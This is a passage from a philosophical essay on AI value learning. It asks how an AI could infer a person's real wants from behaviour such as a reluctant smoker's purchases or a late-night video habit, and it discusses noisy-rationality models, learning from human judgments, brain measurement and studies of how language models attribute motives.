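He might adopt Railton's standard and use the forecast to find out what Kay would want to want if she knew all the facts. But she may answer differently in the evening than in the middle of a craving, even if she knows the same facts both times, so he has to decide which answer counts. If he chooses the evening answer because craving distorts her judgment, he has already treated the craving as a mistake.

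Even if the neighbor is sure that quitting would be good for the smoker, he still has to decide what he may do about it. He could hide her cigarettes, offer to lock them up, or leave her alone. The offer looks safest, but a reluctant smoker who doesn't foresee her own weakness will refuse it. He would know from his forecast that she was going to refuse and would later be glad if he ignored her refusal, but he would still have to decide whether it gave him a reason to stop.

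## What may an AI conclude if it adopts the human prior?

Kay's neighbor started with human assumptions about what it is to want something and to wish one didn't, but the developers of a program that observes Kay have to supply them. They could write the assumptions down, train the program on people's judgments of one another, measure human brains, or let the program learn the assumptions from text.

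We have three reasons to trust people's judgments of one another's motives. Selection may have favored priors that predict well, people share ancestors with those they judge, and they have tested their judgments in many everyday dealings. A program shares no ancestor with Kay, so whatever produces its outputs is no evidence of what moves her, and it can't use Sober's inference from one's own case. But it can still use the correlation between human minds. If it knows that Harry hides his cigarettes because he regrets smoking, Harry and Kay's common ancestry makes it more likely that Kay hides hers for the same reason. The program can't feel Harry's regret, so it has to rely on his report or some measurement of him.

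| How the program gets the prior | Selection | Common ancestry | Predictive record |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write a model of human bias | Helps only through the writers' intuitions | Justifies using one model for many people | Starts from nothing |
| It learns from people's judgments of each other | Carries over, errors included | Supports the judges, whose minds resemble the target's | Carries over where the copy is faithful |
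| Researchers measure brains | Adds little | Strong, since one brain is evidence about another | Starts from nothing |
| It absorbs text | Carries over weakly, since people also write to flatter, excuse and entertain | Supports writers describing people like themselves | Strong for what people write, less certain for what they do |

### Writing the assumptions down

The commonest hand-written assumption is that people are "noisily rational", choosing better options more often than worse ones. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the usual formula, in which the probability of a choice $c$ depends on its expected utility $U(c)$:

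$$P(c)\propto e^{\beta\,U(c)}.$$

The number β measures how reliably someone picks the better option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she makes fewer mistakes.

Suppose β is 1, and buying cigarettes is worth either one unit more to Kay than walking past or one unit less. If she prefers buying, she will buy 73 percent of the time, and if she prefers walking past, 27 percent. Each purchase multiplies the odds that she prefers buying by about 2.7. A program that starts with odds of 99 to 1 that she prefers walking past will, after ten purchases, put the odds at more than 200 to 1 that she prefers buying. This happens because the program assumes her mistakes are independent, and ten independent mistakes in a row would be very unlikely. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes distort this kind of inference, because human mistakes follow patterns.

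Developers can add known biases to the program, as Evans and colleagues did with present bias. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a list of biases is limited by current psychology, and that a missing bias leads to wrong inferences about what people want. If the program has to learn people's biases along with their wants, it needs some limit on what mistakes they might make. Otherwise, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies again.

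Hand-written models have the advantage that anyone can inspect them. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) presents one of an observer who infers from ambiguous choices how much someone cares about others. Every component has a psychological meaning, so a critic can find the assumption she disagrees with. The model specifies the problem an observer has to solve, not how the brain solves it. If it predicts well, that is some reason to trust its forecasts, but common ancestry gives no reason to think its components describe what happens in Kay's head.

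### Learning from people's judgments

Suppose instead that developers show judges the records of 1,000 smokers, half of them reluctant, and train a program to reproduce the judges' verdicts. If the judges call 80 percent of the reluctant smokers reluctant, and 30 percent of the contented ones, they are right about 750 smokers. A program that copies them perfectly scores 100 percent in training but is also right about only 750. A program that was right about all 1,000 would agree with the judges only 75 percent of the time, so training would push it toward their mistakes.

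The program also learns about the people making the judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any division of behavior into wants and mistakes reflects the culture and personality of the person who made it, and even the wording of the question.

In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong says that the machinery people use to understand each other also leads them to see motives in the weather and the stock market. He concludes that this machinery is a product of human evolution and that aliens would misread us however much they knew. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people can learn what motivation is from examples, as they learn what a doorknob is. Armstrong replied that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations that we put on agents. The commenter responded by imagining a new factory worker whose colleague keeps saying that a machine is "flooping".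 After enough examples, the worker knows roughly what flooping is, though some cases puzzle them both. The commenter argued that aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" from labeled examples in the same way, and eventually "wants".

The commenter seems right that a program without human ancestors could learn how people use the word "want." He concedes that its concept would match ours only in cases far from the borderline. A man reaching for the salt clearly wants it, but the labelers would disagree about whether a woman wants the cigarettes she buys after resolving not to.

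### Measuring the brain

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong says people's preferences are found in their internal models of the world, where they label outcomes as good or bad. For example, someone wondering whether to invite a friend to a film uses a small model containing the film and the friend, and judges one outcome better. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because almost nothing else in the universe affects it. People's words and actions can both differ from these judgments, as when they lie.

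*Figuring out what Alice wants* claims that researchers can identify these judgments, and *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, can partly show how a brain handles a concept. If researchers find the same pattern in a hundred people who report craving, Kay's brain probably has it too, because humans share ancestry. But the label "craving" still comes from what those hundred people said.

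Even a perfect scanner would find that Kay labels tomorrow's cigarette bad in the evening and good in the morning. Armstrong expects this, since he thinks human preferences are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and often undefined. His research agenda combines partial preferences using default rules, which a person's views about her own preferences can override. He tries to write down every choice these rules involve so that other people can see it. Someone has to choose a rule for ranking Kay's evening label against her morning one, because the scanner can't supply it.

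### Training on prediction

Developers begin building a language model by training it to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This training has the same problem as natural selection, because better predictions need not bring more accurate judgments of people's values.

Suppose a program gives a 95 percent chance each morning that Kay will buy cigarettes, and she buys them on 95 mornings in 100. A standard penalty for forecasts is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The program's penalty averages 0.20 a morning, whether it represents her as contented, as reluctant, or as having no wants at all. Suppose another program correctly represents her as reluctant but overestimates her self-control, and gives a 70 percent chance of a purchase. Its penalty averages 0.40. Training to minimize this penalty would favor the first program even if it were wrong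 about what she values.

Unlike natural selection, developers can train an AI on unusual situations, such as offers to lock up tobacco, and can reward something other than forecasts. But to reward correct claims about values, they need examples of correct claims, for which they again depend on people's judgments.

Text may make it easier for an AI to adopt the human prior. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* restates the theorem by saying that a person's wants and biases together contain more information than her behavior does, so assumptions have to supply the rest. But an AI that already understands human concepts might need only a short pointer to the right ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are similarly hopeful that language models approximate the meaning of words such as "helpful" and "honest" from how people use them. They think a language model alone would be a poor model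 of human beings, and suggest building its knowledge of meanings into a more structured account of how people decide.

### Do language models read motives as people do?

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested whether language models that judge someone's morals as people do also attribute the same motives to them. They used a story that other psychologists had already given to groups of 125 and 742 people. In it, a physician bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague finds out and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Respondents rated the colleague's moral character from 1 to 6, and how far the colleague acted from duty, a wish to help, self-interest or a wish to harm someone.

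Five models each answered 200 times for every ending of each version of the story, playing a person of a given age, sex and student status. For the version given to the smaller group, the table shows how ratings changed when the colleague reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet.

| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
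| Wish to help | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of a colleague who reported the fraud, but they didn't think the colleague was any more eager to help others, and they suspected a little more malice. Every model treated the report as a sign of kindness. People who saw malice also judged the colleague's character more harshly, and this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models.

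Someone who compared only the judgments of character would have missed all this, because the models' averages correlated with this group's at 0.90 to 0.95. Each correlation is calculated from just four points, one for each ending. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 even though it rated the character of a colleague who kept quiet (4.09) almost the same as that of one who went to a newspaper (4.08).

The study used a single story and models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Many of the models' ratings were also bunched at the top of the scale, which can distort the links between ratings. Because the colleague is fictional and has no real motive to discover, the experiment measures how closely a model reproduces the human prior, not how accurate the model is. If Haselton and Nettle are correct that people see dangerous traits too readily, the human suspicion of malice may be a mistake,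 and the models' kinder reading might fit real whistleblowers better.

A model could also give ratings similar to people's through quite different processing. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to investigate this. The researchers compare a model's judgments of blame with people's, then check whether they can recover factors such as intention and foreknowledge from the model's internal states. They then strengthen or weaken the internal direction linked to one factor and see whether the model assigns more or less blame. If changing the direction for intention changes the blame, the model probably uses something like the human concept of intention, though it could still apply that concept to the wrong people.

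Other experiments test whether models can infer wants from behavior. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to propose an agent's possible goals and a Bayesian calculation like Baker and colleagues' to weigh them. It reports that this combination does better than language models alone. But people designed the calculation, so its success doesn't show that a language model has learned from text how wants lead to actions.

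*Inferring the Unspoken* tested whether models could watch demonstrations of everyday tasks and name the preference behind them. Gemini-3.1-Pro correctly named about 63 percent of preferences between options and 52 percent of preferences about sequences. After demonstrations in which someone washed fruit before cutting it, the model often went straight to the cutting. The researchers suggest that it responded to the objects in view and missed the pattern. A person might overlook the washing too, but most would know why somebody does it, which makes it easier to notice.

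### Armstrong's assumption

Armstrong's solution is to state the human prior as an explicit assumption. In *Humans interpreting humans*, he proposes that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about the other's actual preferences and rationality. An AI that adopts this assumption can dismiss the theory that Kay hates cigarettes and always does what she hates, because no human observer would think so.

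Some people find the assumption too obvious to need stating. In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong answers that they don't really disagree with him, since he accepts it too. But being "informative" is a weak requirement. A judge who calls 80 percent of reluctant smokers and 30 percent of contented smokers reluctant meets it, and so does one whose figures are 51 and 49 percent. The AI may conclude that a human observer would take Kay to be reluctant. How much confidence to place in that verdict depends on the judges' accuracy, which the assumption doesn't specify.

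A commenter argued that when one person is angry with another, both know what the anger means, but an outsider might not know whether it is a friend's passing tantrum, a joke, or a decision to kill. So an AI also has to learn what people expect to follow from the motives they attribute to each other.

### From one value to another

Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) thinks that even a perfect reading of behavior would leave most of a person's values unknown, because people never get to act on most of them. His example in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* is Emmanuel Macron's cousin. De Font-Reaulx has never met the cousin, but he is sure that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health.

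He proposes that an AI do the same. An outcome's value to a person is its worth in itself plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she values. Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −10 and its absence 0, and believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 30 percent to 10 percent. Her expected loss falls from 3 to 1, so being vaccinated is worth 2 to her even if she gets nothing else from it. Conversely, an AI that sees her get vaccinated can conclude that she wants to avoid flu, and therefore that she would probably welcome other ways of avoiding it.

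Statistics can show what people value in some domains, as when Spotify predicts what someone will enjoy from the habits of millions of listeners. De Font-Reaulx argues that this approach fails for highly personal situations and for events that have never happened. His method can still reach a conclusion about an unprecedented catastrophe, because people would lose things the AI already knows they value.

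It would also spread mistakes. If an AI wrongly concludes that Kay values smoking for its own sake, it will infer that she values cheaper cigarettes and shops that open earlier. The calculation needs a sound starting point, and behavior alone doesn't provide one, because the calculation would work just as well if we reversed all of Miriam's values and supposed that she pursues what she disvalues. De Font-Reaulx leaves open a case similar to Kay's, asking whether an AI should help someone to smoke if he smokes only because he falsely believes it is nearly harmless.

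### Reasons and roles

Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, distinguish the question of which values AI systems should have from the technical question of how to give them those values. They note that technical proposals often assume the answer to the first question is human preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge that assumption, and doubt that one scale of value, like the one in de Font-Reaulx's calculation, can represent everything people care about. Someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may think neither option is better, but also not think they are equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three steps: a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the standards against each other where she can, and then acts.

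To account for mistakes, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming "resource rationality", meaning that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Acting from habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. An AI assuming this would give more weight to decisions people took after longer thought. The researchers hope this avoids the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found with simplicity, and it does make the wholesale reversals look absurd, since nobody saves effort in order to get what she hates. It helps less with Kay, the smoker. If she buys out of habit to save effort, her evening resolution counts for more, but a contented smoker buys out of habit too. The assumption that longer thought reveals what people value is also normative, though attractive.

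They want each AI system to meet standards appropriate to its role, such as that of a good assistant, rather than simply satisfy Kay's preferences, even if it knew them. The people the system affects would negotiate those standards. An assistant would then not need to settle what Kay really wants before refusing to hide her cigarettes, much as a good pharmacist follows rules that don't depend on judging each customer's motives. But a good assistant also notices when a request would defeat the purpose Kay had in making it, which requires some view of her motives.

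### Defining values by evolution

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes defining "human values" as the evolved adaptations that lead humans, as social animals, to prefer some outcomes over others. These include a liking for parks and a sense of fairness. An advanced AI that wanted to learn our values could then look for them in a scientific field, evolutionary psychology. The post claims only to define what the AI should learn, and it acknowledges that much of the field's current content is plausible guesswork and that evolved intuitions leave many questions open.

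Armstrong and Mindermann's point that human goals are not evolution's goals applies only partly here. The post doesn't equate values with reproductive success, and on its account a love of sugar would count as a value even where sugar now shortens lives. But it also suggests that evolutionary theory could show when people are wrong about what they want, by identifying maladaptive preferences. A couple who use contraception because they want no children are acting maladaptively in the evolutionary sense, yet they may be making no mistake. To call Kay's craving an error and the couple's choice a value, we need some standard other than adaptation.

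The post runs into much the same difficulty. In its example, an AI must decide whether to respect our taste for sugar and fat or the tastes we would have if we had evolved for modern life. The post concedes that evolutionary psychology "doesn't really answer this question" and falls back on asking what we would want if we knew more and thought faster. That is an older proposal by Yudkowsky, which the post was meant to replace.

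A commenter objected that human values conflict with each other and include ambition and dominance, which would be dangerous in an AI. He added that evolved morality favors one's own tribe, while concern for everyone is a late development. The post's author replied that the definition covers only what nearly everyone shares and leaves the rest open. This limit makes the definition safer but excludes most of what an assistant would need to know about Kay.

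### Five years of video clips

All these approaches have the most trouble where life differs from the conditions in which people formed their assumptions. Suppose Omar has used a video app every night for five years. He opens it at ten, the clips autoplay, and he stops at about one. At nine on most evenings he sets his phone to lock the app at eleven, then overrides the lock when it comes on. An AI assistant has the complete log and must decide how to arrange his evenings.

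People usually treat persistence as a sign that someone wants something. An ancestor who spent three hours a night at some task had to keep working, so he presumably cared about the result. But someone using a video app will keep watching unless he makes an effort to stop, and the feed chooses each clip to hold his attention. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many researchers who build such systems assume that people find most rewarding whatever they are most likely to engage with.

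The assistant's conclusion depends heavily on what it counts as a choice. Suppose each clip Omar lets play is slight evidence, 1.05 to 1, that he would rather watch than sleep, and setting the lock is strong evidence, 100 to 1, that he would rather sleep. If he watches 150 clips and the assistant counts each one separately, the clips favor watching by about 1,500 to 1, or about 15 to 1 with the lock included. If it counts the whole session as one decision, the combined evidence favors sleep by about 95 to 1. The log doesn't show which count is right, because the next clip starts whether or not he decides anything.

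The assistant could ask other people what they make of the log. They describe Omar's behavior with words our ancestors didn't need, such as "addicted" or "unwinding", and learned ideas like these may serve the assistant better than inherited ones. But the answer depends on whom it asks, because people who grew up with such apps may choose a different word from people who didn't. It could follow de Font-Reaulx and infer from Omar's six o'clock alarm that he values rest, and so would value stopping earlier. That would fail if he believes the clips help him fall asleep. Or it could follow Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and trust the decision he thinks about longest, which is probably the lock. But he might think hard one Sunday and conclude that he needs those three hours because nobody asks him for anything during them.

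Armstrong has since worked on what he calls concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly to changed conditions, such as applying "hot dog" to a new combination of sausage and bread (AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, 2022). "Wanting" has at least two natural extensions to Omar's evenings. What he wants could be what he keeps doing when he is free to stop, or what he arranges in advance. The two agree in most of the situations where people learned the word, so those examples don't favor either.

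The assistant could try to restore something like the old conditions by turning off autoplay at eleven, so that Omar has to tap the screen for each new clip. An assistant trained only to forecast his evenings would have no reason to do this, because it already predicts them well. If he keeps tapping until one o'clock, he probably does want to watch. If he puts the phone down at five past eleven, he may have wanted to sleep all along, or he may have stopped because stopping had become easier.
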